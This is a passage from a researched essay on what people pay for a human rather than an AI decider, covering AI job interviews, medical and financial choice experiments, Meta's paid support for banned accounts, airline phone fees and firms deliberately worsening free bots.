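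Applicants interviewed by the AI didn't seem to resent it. They accepted offers about as often as those interviewed by humans, were as willing to recommend the firm to a friend, and reported similar levels of stress and comfort. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, 70% found the AI call a positive experience. Applicants found the conversation less natural, however. About 5% ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and the agent had technical problems in 7% of cases. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% with human interviewers to 3.30% with the AI.

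Applicants who insisted on a human interviewer here lowered their chance of an offer by about one percentage point on average, so if PSG had charged for human interviewers, they would have been paying for worse odds.

A person still made the hiring decision, and the AI was easier to schedule, so it would be a mistake to conclude that 78% of people prefer to have a machine judge them. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, quotes Jabarian as saying that the attraction of AI is that "it's always available". Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast discussion of the experiment, also gives flexible scheduling and immediate availability as the probable explanation. But Jabarian told Poets&Quants for Execs, in *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, that the choice was "not just a convenience issue". To settle the question,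 somebody would have to offer applicants a human interviewer at equally short notice.

The applicants were also unusual in some ways. They were seeking entry-level jobs, such as call-centre work, through one recruitment firm in one country, and most expected AI to benefit both themselves and society. Those attitudes predicted who chose the AI. An experienced manager who thinks her career needs explaining might choose differently. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist. The appointment doesn't undermine the randomisation, and he and Henkel had registered the experiment in advance, but it is another reason to repeat the experiment at a different firm.

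### Applicants who stay away

Applicants who dislike AI enough may not apply at all, and so never appear among the people choosing. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment in which each of 4,562 jobseekers was told that AI would match them with employers, that people would, or nothing about who would do it. Participation was about a quarter lower in the AI group than in either of the others.

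The two groups faced different situations, which may explain why this result seems at odds with the enthusiasm for Anna. PSG's applicants had already applied and passed an initial screening, and they knew that a recruiter would judge them. The jobseekers who stayed away were reacting to an AI that would match them with employers in the first place. They also may not have disliked the AI itself. The researchers present the experiment as a study of expectations of competition, and a jobseeker who thinks that AI will bring in stronger rivals has a reason to stay out even if she considers it fair.

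Employers can also automate interviews in ways that differ from PSG's. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, examine one in which applicants answer set questions through an online platform, with no interviewer, human or AI. They note that employers now widely use algorithms to assess these answers. When an algorithm assesses the answers, applicants have neither a conversation nor a human judge, and Anna's popularity is weak evidence of how they would feel about that.

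### What a choice gives away

The PSG applicants who chose the AI had significantly lower language and analytical scores than those who chose a recruiter. An employer who noticed this could learn something about an applicant from her choice, before interviewing her. Brian Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi work out the consequences in *Choice as Signal*, summarised in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*. They used the experiment's data to model how applicants behave, and compared offering a choice with assigning interviewers at random. The findings are provisional, as the team was still submitting its research to a journal in August 2026, according to Florida State University's *FSU economics professor studying AI’s impact on hiring* (2026).

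In the simplest case, each applicant picks the interviewer she thinks will show her at her best, and the employer ignores the choice. Suppose Ana has a 40% chance of passing with the AI and 30% with a person, while Ben's chances are the reverse. Random assignment gives each of them a 35% chance on average, and choosing raises it to 40%, though neither is any better at the job. If the employer keeps judging interviews as it did before, it will hire more people, including more poor matches, so applicants gain and the employer loses.

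The employer can correct for this by treating the choice as evidence. An invented example helps show who loses from this correction. There are 200 applicants for 45 jobs, half of them strong and half weak, but the employer can't see which are which. Interviews go well for 60 of the strong applicants and 30 of the weak ones. Under random assignment, the employer can't tell these 90 apart, so it hires 45 of them by lot and gets, on average, 30 strong workers and 15 weak ones.

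Now the employer offers a choice without telling anyone that it will take note of the answer. As at PSG, weak applicants are more inclined to choose the AI: 80 of the 100 do so, compared with 60 of the strong. To keep the sums simple, the interviews go as well as before. The 90 good interviews then divide like this:

| Good interviews | Strong applicants | Weak applicants | Share who are strong |
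|---|---|---|---|
| With a person | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| With the AI | 36 | 24 | 60% |

The employer does best to hire all 30 people who interviewed well with a person, then draw the other 15 by lot from the 60 who interviewed well with the AI. This gives it 33 strong workers and 12 weak ones. A strong applicant's chance of a job rises from 30% to 33%, and a weak applicant's falls from 15% to 12%. In Jabarian and Reshidi's model, too, the firm hires more accurately, high-ability applicants benefit and low-ability applicants lose.

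The averages don't show how much an applicant's chances depend on her choice of interviewer. A good interview with the AI used to give her an even chance of a job, and now it gives her one in four. This is true even for a strong applicant who picked the AI only because it was available that evening, and she would not know that her choice had lowered her chances.

If applicants find out, weak ones have a reason to choose a person so that they pass for strong. As more of them do so, the employer learns less from the choice, and choosing a person becomes less of an advantage. Some weak applicants still choose the AI because they would interview so badly with a person that they are better off with the AI, even if choosing it suggests they are weak. In the model, when both sides understand this, firms and high-ability applicants gain slightly, and low-ability applicants remain worse off than under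 random assignment.

Letting applicants choose their interviewer can leave a weak applicant worse off, because the employer can learn something from her choice. Even if she picks the interviewer she would have got anyway, her choice counts for or against her, and refusing to choose would presumably count as well. Random assignment protects her because it doesn't depend on anything she knows about herself. Chicago Booth suggests that policymakers who want to protect vulnerable applicants might require arbitrary assignment or limit how firms use the data. In the researchers' simulations, combining human and AI screening produced the highest overall welfare.

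The same reasoning could apply to a refused borrower who pays $75 for an underwriter to read her file. The underwriter has reason to start each review favourably if the people most likely to pay for one know that they can repay, but suspiciously if they are desperate. This is speculative. Customers couldn't find out which group is more likely to pay, but a lender with a few thousand paid reviews on file easily could.

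### When people pick the machine

People's choices seem to depend a lot on what the human could do that the machine couldn't. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, the human had no extra information or special powers, and participants chose the algorithm most of the time. In the student experiment, most workers paid for a human who could set the rule aside. At PSG, people could choose the AI without giving up a human judge. A loan applicant who thinks an underwriter would understand her odd year of income differs from all of these people because she expects the human to learn something the software can't.

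Expected prejudice can push people towards a machine. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) found in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* that using AI in recruitment for technology jobs narrowed the gap between women's and men's application completion rates. Their survey evidence suggested that women expected bias from human evaluators. The paintings in Hamburg had no such effect, but a stranger's taste in art is a weak substitute for prejudice that someone has experienced. But prejudice can't account for most of the choices at PSG, since about 94% of the people who answered the question after a human interview reported no gender discrimination. Expected prejudice probably matters a great deal to a minority of applicants and little to the rest.

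Embarrassment can also lead people to prefer a machine. *Robots Do Not Judge* (Holthöwer and van Doorn, 2023) found that customers buying products such as medication for a sexually transmitted disease felt less judged by a robot than by a person, and so preferred the robot. Those robots served customers but made no decisions about them. A borrower explaining a gambling debt or an applicant who knows her English is poor might well feel the same, which would fit the lower test scores of those who chose Anna. However, people randomly assigned to Anna reported about as much stress as those who got a recruiter, so the evidence that embarrassment drove the choice is weak.

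The timing of the choice may matter more than any of this. In all of these experiments, people chose before they knew the result. Someone who picked the algorithm because it was quick and free and seemed no worse than a loan officer has good reason to want the loan officer once the algorithm turns her down.

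## What experiments find people would pay for a human decider

In most of the experiments where people picked their decider, choosing a person cost nothing, so the results show which decider people preferred but not how much they would pay for one. Other researchers have put a price on the choice, with figures ranging from below zero to more than $150. The range is wide largely because they priced different things, such as a doctor's consultation in one case and a stock forecast in another. Hardly anyone has measured what people would pay to have a human make a decision about them.

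### Health care

Medicine has the most evidence. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, an August 2026 systematic review by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, includes 28 discrete choice experiments in which patients, clinicians or members of the public chose between imaginary medical services that used AI. Of the 30 medical situations the experiments covered, effectiveness, such as the accuracy of a diagnosis, mattered most in 17, cost in four, and responsibility in two.

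These rankings partly reflect the options people were offered. In one Chinese experiment, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while the time to a diagnosis ranged only from 0 to 30 minutes, so differences in accuracy could influence choices more.

Ten of the studies value some feature in money or time, and a few of those values concern human involvement. *Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Consultations*, an abstract by Yim, Chung and colleagues for a conference in November 2026, describes a newer experiment from Hong Kong that measures the value of human involvement more directly.

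| Respondents | What they valued | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis patients, China | A physician working with an AI, over an AI alone | $3.25 |
| General public, Australia | Radiotherapy in which AI assists, over AI that acts autonomously | $79 |
| Radiotherapy professionals, Australia | AI that assists, over AI that acts autonomously | 32 minutes |
| General public, China (2017) | A clinician working with an AI, over a clinician alone | $2.24 |
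| Adults, Hong Kong | A human clinician, over an AI alone | $66.90 to $157.90 |

The Australian public's figure is about 24 times that of the Chinese patients. This gap is weak evidence about who dislikes machines more, because incomes differ between the two countries and the prices in the surveys presumably did too. The professionals' 32 minutes is easier to interpret because the same people valued keeping accuracy at its current level at 111 minutes, so human oversight mattered to them, but less than a third as much as avoiding worse results.

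The review's figures are probably not typical. Zhang and colleagues list only the highest and lowest value from each study, so their table omits the value of a doctor's involvement when it fell between the two. They also convert ¥0.83 to $0.85, when it should be about 12 cents, so the original studies are a safer source for exact figures.

Respondents to the Chinese survey from 2017 would have paid extra for a doctor and an AI together, but people in the Hong Kong experiment liked that combination less than a doctor alone, though more than an AI alone. Both groups wanted a doctor involved.

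Patients may value doctors partly for a manner that software can imitate. South Koreans choosing a mental health chatbot would have paid about $2.31 a month for one that showed facial expressions and responded with empathy, and about 63 cents a month for one that looked like a person instead of a robot.

### How a choice becomes a price

The Hong Kong experiment shows how researchers can estimate a dollar figure without asking people to name one. Yim and colleagues had 713 adults choose between imaginary consultations that differed in who conducted them, diagnostic accuracy, cost, waiting time, appointment length and follow-up. A statistical model then estimated a coefficient for each feature, which measures how much that feature raises or lowers a consultation's appeal. Replacing the human clinician with an AI lowered the appeal by 0.56 to 0.82 points, depending on the medical specialty,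 with larger drops where the risks were higher.

Dividing that loss by the appeal lost per extra dollar of cost converts it to dollars. The abstract gives no coefficient for cost, but if each extra dollar lowered appeal by 0.008 points, the loss would be worth 0.56 ÷ 0.008 = $70. An average respondent would then be indifferent between a human consultation and an otherwise identical AI consultation that was $70 cheaper.

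With the same invented cost coefficient, the larger loss of 0.82 points would be worth $102.50, about one and a half times the value of the smaller loss. But the highest reported figure, $157.90, is more than twice the lowest, so respondents were presumably less sensitive to price in some specialties than in others. Someone who cares little about the price of heart treatment will seem to value a human cardiologist highly, even if she dislikes machines no more than anyone else.

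A large dollar figure can also reflect a fairly mild preference. In the simplest version of such a model, a coefficient of 0.56 means that about 64% of people would choose the human if everything else were equal, and 0.82 means about 69%, so about a third of patients would choose the AI even at the same price. The shares choosing the human are close to the 60% to 65% who did so in Bambauer and Risch's survey when the two deciders' error rates were unknown or equal.

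People also differ widely around the average. Yim and colleagues found three groups, which they call pragmatic, performance-oriented and AI-averse. The AI-averse group knew the most about AI, so a better understanding of the technology seems unlikely to eliminate the premium for a human.

### Belief and dislike

A premium for a human can reflect a belief that humans do the job better, or a dislike of machines that would remain even if they did it equally well. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates the two in an economic model. In the model, an evaluator starts with a belief about how able humans and machines are on average, sees some evidence about the work in front of her, and combines the two. The more precise the evidence, the less her starting belief counts. If the evidence for the human's work and the machine's is equally good, it follows that:

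> Premium for the human = (1 − weight on the evidence) × (believed ability of humans − believed ability of machines) + extra dislike of machines

Suppose a patient thinks doctors' greater ability is worth $50 a visit, and would also pay $20 simply to avoid a machine. With no evidence, she would pay a premium of $70 for a doctor. If she sees that doctors and the machine have equally good track records, and gives that evidence a weight of 0.8, the premium falls to 0.2 × $50 + $20 = $30. If the evidence convinced her completely, she would pay only the $20.

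The Hong Kong respondents were told how accurate each imaginary consultation would be. Some of them probably doubted that an AI could be that accurate, or thought that a doctor would notice things that a diagnostic accuracy rate leaves out. Their premium of $67 to $158 is therefore probably an overestimate of what they would pay just to avoid a machine.

Antoniou also ran an online experiment in which participants judged whether five answers to economic questions were correct. Some participants believed that human economists had written the answers, and others that AI chatbots had. Participants did not systematically favour the answers they believed were human. This fits with people neither believing humans are superior nor disliking machines, at least for economics answers. In theory, the same result could also arise if people thought machines more able but disliked them, and the two effects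 cancelled out.

### Finance

In finance experiments with bids backed by real money, people have bid at least as much for a machine's advice as for a human's. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, showed 311 students in Osaka charts of a year of share prices and had them forecast each price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points, minus one point for each percentage point of error. After making ten forecasts alone, the students bid between 0 and 10 points for advice, against a randomly drawn price, and then forecast the same ten share prices again.

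Each student could buy advice from only one source and didn't know about the others. The average bid was 4.97 points for an algorithm's forecasts, 4.21 for the average forecast of 198 certified financial analysts, and 3.02 for the average forecast of other students. The researchers had predicted that the analysts would come first. The algorithm's lead over the analysts is weak evidence of a real difference, since chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in ten (p = 0.095). The lead was also small, because a point was worth 6 yen and the difference therefore came to about 4.5 yen per forecast, or a few US cents.

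Students bid too much because they expected too much of the advice. The algorithm's forecasts were the worst of the three. To avoid losing money on average, students should have bid nothing for the algorithm's forecasts, at most 1.94 points for the analysts' and at most 1.11 for the other students'. In a second experiment, Hanaki and colleagues gave participants frequent, detailed feedback on what the advice had gained them, and they still bid too much. People who bid a lot for a human decider might well be making the same kind of mistake, so a high bid isn't evidence that the human decides well.

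Hanaki and colleagues summarise two other financial experiments, both from 2023, in which people could hand over the whole decision. Holzmeister and colleagues found that clients were keenest to delegate their investments to an algorithm, then to an expert whose pay depended on the results, and last to an expert on a fixed fee. Clients who chose to delegate were willing to pay similar amounts for all three, but the researchers asked only these clients for a price, so the comparison left out anyone who disliked algorithms too much to use one. Germann and Merkle found that people choosing between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm cared about returns and had no strong preference between the two.

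These experiments all measure what people would pay for advice or a service, which they can ignore or drop. None measures what people would pay to have a human make a decision about them. The results are still some evidence against the idea that people will generally pay more for a human, because a general dislike of machines should have shown up in their bids.

### Work

If workers dislike being managed by a machine, employers should have to pay them more to accept it, as they often do for noisy or dangerous work. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential. It would be another way to measure how much workers value a human decider, and the best evidence so far suggests that it is close to zero.

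In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) had 2,172 Dutch adults read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker whose factory was introducing a new safety system. The system watched for hazards, missing protective equipment and signs of fatigue, and told workers how to respond, such as by taking a break. Trained human supervisors, an AI or both did the monitoring, depending on the version. Respondents rated the job before and after reading about the system.

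Respondents expected the worker to be less satisfied under the AI than under human supervisors, by 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly a sixth of a point on a seven-point scale. They also expected him to find the job a little less meaningful and less useful to society. Adding human supervisors to the AI hardly helped, as the expected drop in satisfaction was still 0.12 standard deviations. In the experiments on fairness, by contrast, human involvement repaired much of the damage. Perhaps respondents disliked the constant surveillance by software, which adding a human does not reduce.

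Respondents also named a fair monthly salary for the job, typically about €2,800. The AI had no significant effect on this figure, and the margin of error makes an average premium of more than about €15 a month, or half a per cent of the wage, unlikely. The combined system slightly lowered the fair wage, by about €27 a month among respondents who read the survey attentively, whereas compensation would have raised it. In the journal version of the paper, Nikolova concludes that there is "no consistent evidence of a compensating wage differential".

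That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because respondents judged a fair wage for a fictional stranger rather than the raise they would demand for themselves. The salary options also came in steps of €500, so someone who thought the worker deserved an extra €50 would usually have picked the same option as someone who thought the worker deserved no extra pay. The AI only watched for hazards, and a worker might want much more money to let software decide whether she keeps her job.

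In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested AI managers that did decide people's pay. In a workplace set up inside the video game Minecraft, 382 workers spent three ten-minute rounds trying to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the worker received 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to a human manager, a human with an AI adviser, or one of two AI managers.

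Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. One AI manager, which followed rules about the pace of progress, paid 18 cents, about 40% less, yet its workers were about as motivated as those with human managers and thought their treatment just as fair. A second AI manager, trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents, and its workers rated it as less fair and lost motivation.

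Dong and colleagues think people take a poor rating less personally when it comes from a machine. Under human managers, workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether they were rated above or below their own assessment of their skill. It depended on this much less under the rule-based AI. The researchers warn that employers could use this to exploit workers quietly.

The ratings suggest a simpler explanation for part of the result. The rule-based AI rated workers as intermediate 88% of the time, which is also how most of them rated themselves. It wasn't significantly more likely than a human to rate people below their own assessment. It mainly saved money by almost never rating anyone as advanced, whereas human managers gave that rating 46% of the time. Workers couldn't talk to each other, so they had no way of knowing that a human would have paid them more. The cut was also small,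 at 11 cents a round or 33 cents over the session, compared with their fee of $7.80.

These workers also could not choose their manager, so the 40% does not measure how much they would pay to have one manager rather than another. To measure that, the researchers would have had to tell workers what each manager usually paid and let them choose.

### Saying and paying

Premiums are largest in surveys where nobody paid and smallest in experiments with money at stake. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, looked for this gap in a single experiment. They gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half knew that an AI had written it, and the rest believed that Brown had. About halfway through, the researchers stopped the story and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to finish it, and how many minutes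 of typing they would do. A random draw then set the price, so readers' answers affected what they had to give up.

Readers who knew that the story came from an AI rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than other readers did, and found it less authentic and more predictable. But they offered only 0.2 cents less to finish reading it, a difference that chance could easily explain, and were willing to do almost exactly as much work. About 37% of all readers said they would pay more for a human's writing. Within this group, those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but offered about as much to finish it.

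Abel and Johnson's experiment isn't quite precise enough to show that people's professed preference for humans disappears when they have to pay for it. Across all readers, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an extra 4.8 cents in payment, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations should have reduced payments for the AI's story by about 1.3 cents. The margin of error on the difference in payments is roughly two cents either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a reduction that small. It can rule out a large premium for human writing, but not one in proportion to the ratings.

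Readers also saw only one label each, so those shown the AI label had no human version of the story to compare it with. Respondents in a discrete choice experiment see "AI" and "human" side by side, which draws attention to the difference and perhaps hints at the respectable answer. A refused borrower considering a $75 review also compares the two, since she has the machine's decision and can pay for a person's. In that respect, the surveys are closer to her situation than the story experiment is, although they are weaker evidence of whether she would really pay.

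There is little direct evidence on how far the medical figures overstate what patients would pay. According to Zhang and colleagues, discrete choice experiments have predicted more than 93% of choices correctly, but none of the AI studies they reviewed checked its predictions against what people later did.

### The size of the premium

People say they would pay between a few dollars and $158 extra for a human in a medical consultation. The preference for a human seems reliable, even if the amounts don't. In experiments with real bids, the premium for a human is about zero for a story and, if anything, negative for a stock forecast. A sensible guess is that when a human and an algorithm are equally good at a routine decision, most people would pay little or nothing extra for the human and a minority would pay a lot. That minority could be enough to support a market, since a lender can sell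 human reviews even if the average applicant doesn't want one.

The experiment with the student workers comes closest to measuring what people would pay to have a human make a decision about them. Most of the students paid 10 cents for a human who could set the rule aside. But 10 cents was the only price offered, so nobody knows how much more they would have paid. They also chose before they had lost anything.

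Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on people whom a machine has just refused something they need. A lender could do it by offering refused applicants a human review at a randomly chosen fee, say $0, $25 or $75, and recording who buys one. It would have to tell some of them how often reviewers reverse a refusal, to separate the value they place on being heard from overestimates of their chance of success. It could also offer some applicants a conversation with an employee who openly has no power to change the result, and the amount they paid would be a fairly clean measure of how much they value being heard.

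## Where access to a person is sold, and why firms sell it

Paid human review of refused loans is still speculative, but a similar market already exists on social media. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses automated systems to ban accounts it thinks have broken its rules. It also sells a subscription that includes help from its staff, and some people buy it hoping to get a banned account back.

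### Meta's ban waves

Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to McConnell in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. McConnell is a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. He accepts that many of the bans are legitimate but calls many others inexplicable. Even a tiny error rate would harm a lot of people. If Meta disabled two billion accounts a year and got one in 10,000 wrong, it would wrongly disable 200,000.

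In January 2025, Meta conceded that "too many people find themselves wrongly locked up in 'Facebook jail'", as quoted in CHOICE's *Blocked* (2025). By August, tens of thousands of people were complaining that Meta had wrongly banned them, according to BBC reporting excerpted in Slashdot's *What Made Meta Suddenly Ban Tens of Thousands of Accounts?*. Meta admitted to wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied any wider problem, though it often reversed bans that the BBC asked about.

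Meta had accused some of these users of child sexual exploitation, so they feared a visit from the police as well as losing their photographs and customers. One man in the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* got his account back after two months, but Meta banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about his case.

The complaints continued in 2026. Eric Cunningham, a teacher in Chicago, told CBS News that Meta had rejected his appeal within minutes, which convinced him that no person had read it (*More Facebook, Instagram users say accounts wrongly banned over "sickening" allegations*). In Brazil, the non-profit CTRL+Z has counted 154 complaints from news outlets and journalists since 2025, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*. A judge ordered Meta to restore one small newspaper's page within five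 days or pay about $97 for each day late. Weeks later, the page was still offline and the editors hadn't reached a human at Meta.

In March 2026, Meta announced that AI would do more of the work of judging accounts and handling appeals, and it later laid off staff who had done that work. A spokesman quoted in The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) said the new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He blamed older tools for five wrongful bans that the New York Times had raised. Outsiders can't check the 13% without knowing how Meta counts a mistake. If Meta counts only the mistakes that its appeals process corrects, for instance, rejecting more appeals would make the figure look better.

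Some bans still result from a human reviewer's decision. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announces a case in which a human reviewer decided that an Instagram profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders broke the rules, and Meta then disabled the account. Someone who pays to reach a human may therefore be appealing a human's decision without knowing it.

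### What the subscription includes

Meta began selling support in 2023 as part of Meta Verified, a subscription that cost about $12 a month, or $14.99 through its apps. Subscribers got a verified badge and, as Fortune (2023) reported, the promise of "access to a real person" for common account problems. In September 2026, Meta (2026) launched a wider range of subscriptions called Meta One. The four plans for businesses and creators differ in how much human help they include, according to Meta's description of their benefits:

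| Plan | Starting price per month | Human support |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | $14.99 | None listed |
| Advanced | $49.99 | One chat a month |
| Expert | $149 | Five chats or calls a month |
| Max | $499 | As often as the subscriber needs |

Under Meta's new plans, access to a person costs at least $49.99 a month, more than three times the old price. Meta still advertises Meta Verified with round-the-clock chat or email support for $14.99, but warns that this support may not be available to all subscribers. Meta first tested the new arrangement in countries including Saudi Arabia and Thailand, where it reserved human agents for the $49.99 plan, Quartz (2026) reported in May.

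None of these plans promises a new decision about a ban. The agents "assist with handling issues", which might mean anything from reversing a decision to sending someone a link. A subscriber's account must also be active and in good standing, so someone whose account Meta has disabled needs to have subscribed before the ban or to use another account.

Paying Meta for support can fail whether a user subscribes before or after losing an account. Jenny French, who ran a business in Britain teaching firms to use Instagram, had subscribed months before Meta disabled her account in 2023. She told The Information that she couldn't contact support because she could only reach it through the account she had lost. Other users opened new accounts to pay for support, and some said Meta disabled those too, because it forbids banned users from opening another.

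### Whether paying works

Paying for support sometimes gets an account restored. *Paying Meta for 'Verified' Facebook customer service still can't restore stolen account* (Koury and Sierra, 2024) describes a woman in California, Tova Ridgway, who had tried for months to recover an account that hackers had stolen. She paid $14.99 for a month of Meta Verified, and a live agent restored the account within a day. In 2023, Social Media Today reported that Mark Bowness, an Australian who had tried for years to recover an advertising account, got it back within days of subscribing.

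Daniel Gomez, another Californian, paid about $45 for three months. Hackers had used his Facebook profile to set up a fake Instagram account, and Meta suspended him along with the fake account. He had nearly two dozen chats with support, with replies from both people and bots. In the latest, an agent asked whether he was contacting support about bullying, then sent him back to the automated help page that had already failed to help him. Cunningham and George Dixon, an IT analyst in New Jersey whom Meta had accused of child sexual exploitation, also subscribed after their bans, but neither got any help.

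These stories can't show how often paying works, because people whose problem a chat agent fixes have little reason to contact a reporter. Support agents may well be able to confirm who owns an account, which is what Ridgway needed, but not to overturn a ban or suspension, which is what French, Gomez, Dixon and Cunningham needed. That is a guess from a handful of cases, but it would make sense if Meta treats support and rule enforcement as separate jobs.

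Buying the subscription could still make sense for someone who expects it to fail. In Boston 25's *‘More than devastating’*, the owner of a small printing business said that losing her account had cost her several thousand dollars in sales compared with the year before. If reinstatement were worth $3,000 to her, one month at $49.99 would pay for itself by raising her chance of it by 1.7 percentage points. Strong sales of support to banned users would therefore be poor evidence that the support works.

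Other people pay outside the official channels. The Hustle's *Would you pay to get your Instagram account back?* cites a Globe and Mail report on creators and business owners who paid brokers for introductions to insiders at Meta. Publicity is free and seems to work better. CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts* reports that when a Baltimore television station asked about a teenager whose account showed her dogs, Meta apologised and told the family "We got this wrong". Meta evidently has people who can reverse a mistaken ban, but reporters reach them more reliably than subscribers do.

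### The Oversight Board's criticism

In June 2026, the Oversight Board decided its first case about a disabled account, which belonged to a man who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board upheld the ban but expressed concern about how Meta treats account holders in general. Meta's published rules contradict each other, setting a 30-day restriction after five violations on one page and after ten on another. The Board wants Meta to tell people why it disabled their accounts and what part automation played. It also wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing when they appeal, and borderline cases to get priority for human review.

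The Board received comments that met its terms from more than 750 people on the case. Many said that Meta had apparently rejected their appeals with no human involved, and some said that paying for Meta Verified had got them no meaningful help. The Board reported these complaints without investigating whether they were true. Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* points out that the Board isn't making formal recommendations to Meta because the case is a pilot. The Board also doesn't yet have a mandate to hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts.

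The journalist also had trouble reaching a person. Meta did not properly review the threats against her until she had complained twice to employees she knew. The Board observes that someone without such connections would have had no recourse.

### Airline calls

Airlines have charged for human contact for much longer than Meta has. The Spokesman-Review's *Would you pay extra to talk to a human* lists what US airlines charge to book a domestic ticket by phone. Delta and Southwest charge nothing, Alaska $15, United and JetBlue $25, and American $50. The Independent's *Some airlines charge passengers to speak to a human*, from January 2026, gives the same figures for American and JetBlue. Most of the airlines with a fee waive it for their most frequent flyers.

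The caller talks to an agent and gets a ticket. The agent has no decision about her to reverse, but may find a connection that the website didn't offer.

These fees may have little to do with AI. American and other carriers introduced them in 2004, at around $5, when the alternative was an ordinary website. None of the airlines in The Independent's article describes its fee as the price of avoiding AI. The fee could cover the employee's time spent on a telephone booking, but wages have risen far less than tenfold since 2004, so labour costs alone don't easily explain a $50 fee. Perhaps simple bookings have moved online and the remaining calls take longer, or perhaps American has learned that people who telephone will pay more.

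Some of those people have no alternative. Bill McGee of the American Economic Liberties Project told The Spokesman-Review that many Americans can't afford a smartphone or a laptop. They pay the fee because they lack a device, so their payment isn't evidence of how much they like talking to people.

### Advice, re-marks and arbitration

Automated investment services charge extra for human contact. In 2025, the American firm Betterment charged 0.25% of a client's investments a year for a portfolio managed by software, and 0.65% for the same service with access to human financial planners. On $100,000, the planners added $400 a year. They gave advice, which the client could ignore, and software still managed the portfolio. Clients who want to talk through their retirement might find that good value, but they aren't paying for a person to make a new decision about them.

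Texas does sell a new decision on disputed school test scores. Since the 2023–24 school year, software has scored most of the written answers in the state's STAAR tests, and human scorers have checked about a quarter of them. A family or school district can request a re-mark for $50, which the state waives if the score goes up. In 2024, the Dallas school district submitted about 4,600 reading tests for re-marking, and about 44% received higher scores. Dallas picked tests whose scores looked suspicious, so the software's overall error rate is presumably much lower. Texas plans to replace STAAR in the 2027–28 school year.

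The waiver makes the re-mark cheaper for people with a good case. Someone with a 90% chance of a higher score pays $5 on average, since she pays the $50 fee only one time in ten. Someone with a 10% chance pays $45 on average. The fee therefore discourages weak requests without costing much to a student whom the software has clearly marked wrongly, as long as families can judge how strong their case is.

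In arbitration, by contrast, a human arbitrator is standard and AI is offered as the cheaper option. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. The association expected it to cost the parties roughly a third less than the same process with a human arbitrator. Both sides must agree to use it. The AI drafts the decision, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft before it becomes final.

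A party who pays full price has a person read and decide the dispute from the start, while in the cheaper service a person still makes the final decision. People may also accept a discount for using the machine more readily than a surcharge for avoiding it, even if the price difference is the same. In experiments by Castelo and colleagues, passing some of the savings on to customers removed their dislike of service bots.

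### Why a worse bot can be profitable

A firm that charges for human help has a reason to keep the free alternative from being too good. Economists call the general strategy versioning. A firm sells better and worse versions of a product at different prices, and customers choose between them according to how much they are willing to pay.

Firms sometimes make a basic service worse so that more customers will pay for a better one. Jules Dupuit, a French engineer and economist, described railways doing this in 1849. Some ran third-class carriages without roofs, although a roof would have cost them little. Dupuit argued that the companies wanted to frighten passengers who could afford second class out of travelling third, even though this left poorer passengers exposed to the weather.

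Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee took up the idea in *Damaged Goods* (1996), which analyses firms that spend extra money to make a product worse. IBM, for instance, sold a cheaper version of one of its laser printers that was nearly identical to the original but altered to print at half the speed. Deneckere and McAfee showed that this can leave everyone better off, because some people who would otherwise have had no printer get a cheap one. If a firm instead spoils a decent cheap version that people already have, only the firm benefits.

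Suppose that each of a firm's customers needs help once a year. A bot answers everyone for free, and a conversation with an employee costs the firm $6. One customer in five values an employee's help at $25, and the rest value it at less than $6, so they will never pay a fee that covers its cost. The most that anyone in the first group will pay is the difference between what the employee's help is worth to her and what she can get from the bot for nothing:

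| | Decent bot | Worsened bot |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the bot to the first group | $10 | $2 |
| Highest fee they will pay | $15 | $23 |
| Profit on each paid conversation | $9 | $17 |
| Profit averaged over all customers | $1.80 | $3.40 |

The firm therefore gains an average of $1.60 per customer by making the bot worse, minus the profit it loses on customers who leave. If it otherwise earns $40 a year from each customer, and only non-payers leave, the plan stops being worthwhile once 4% of all customers leave.

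Customers lose more than the firm gains. Each person in the first group loses $8, which the firm collects. The other four-fifths still won't pay for an employee, so they're left with the worse bot. Like Dupuit's third-class passengers, they get worse service because of a price meant for other customers. If the bot's value to them falls from $4 to $1, they lose $3 each, or $2.40 averaged over all customers, with no matching gain to anyone.

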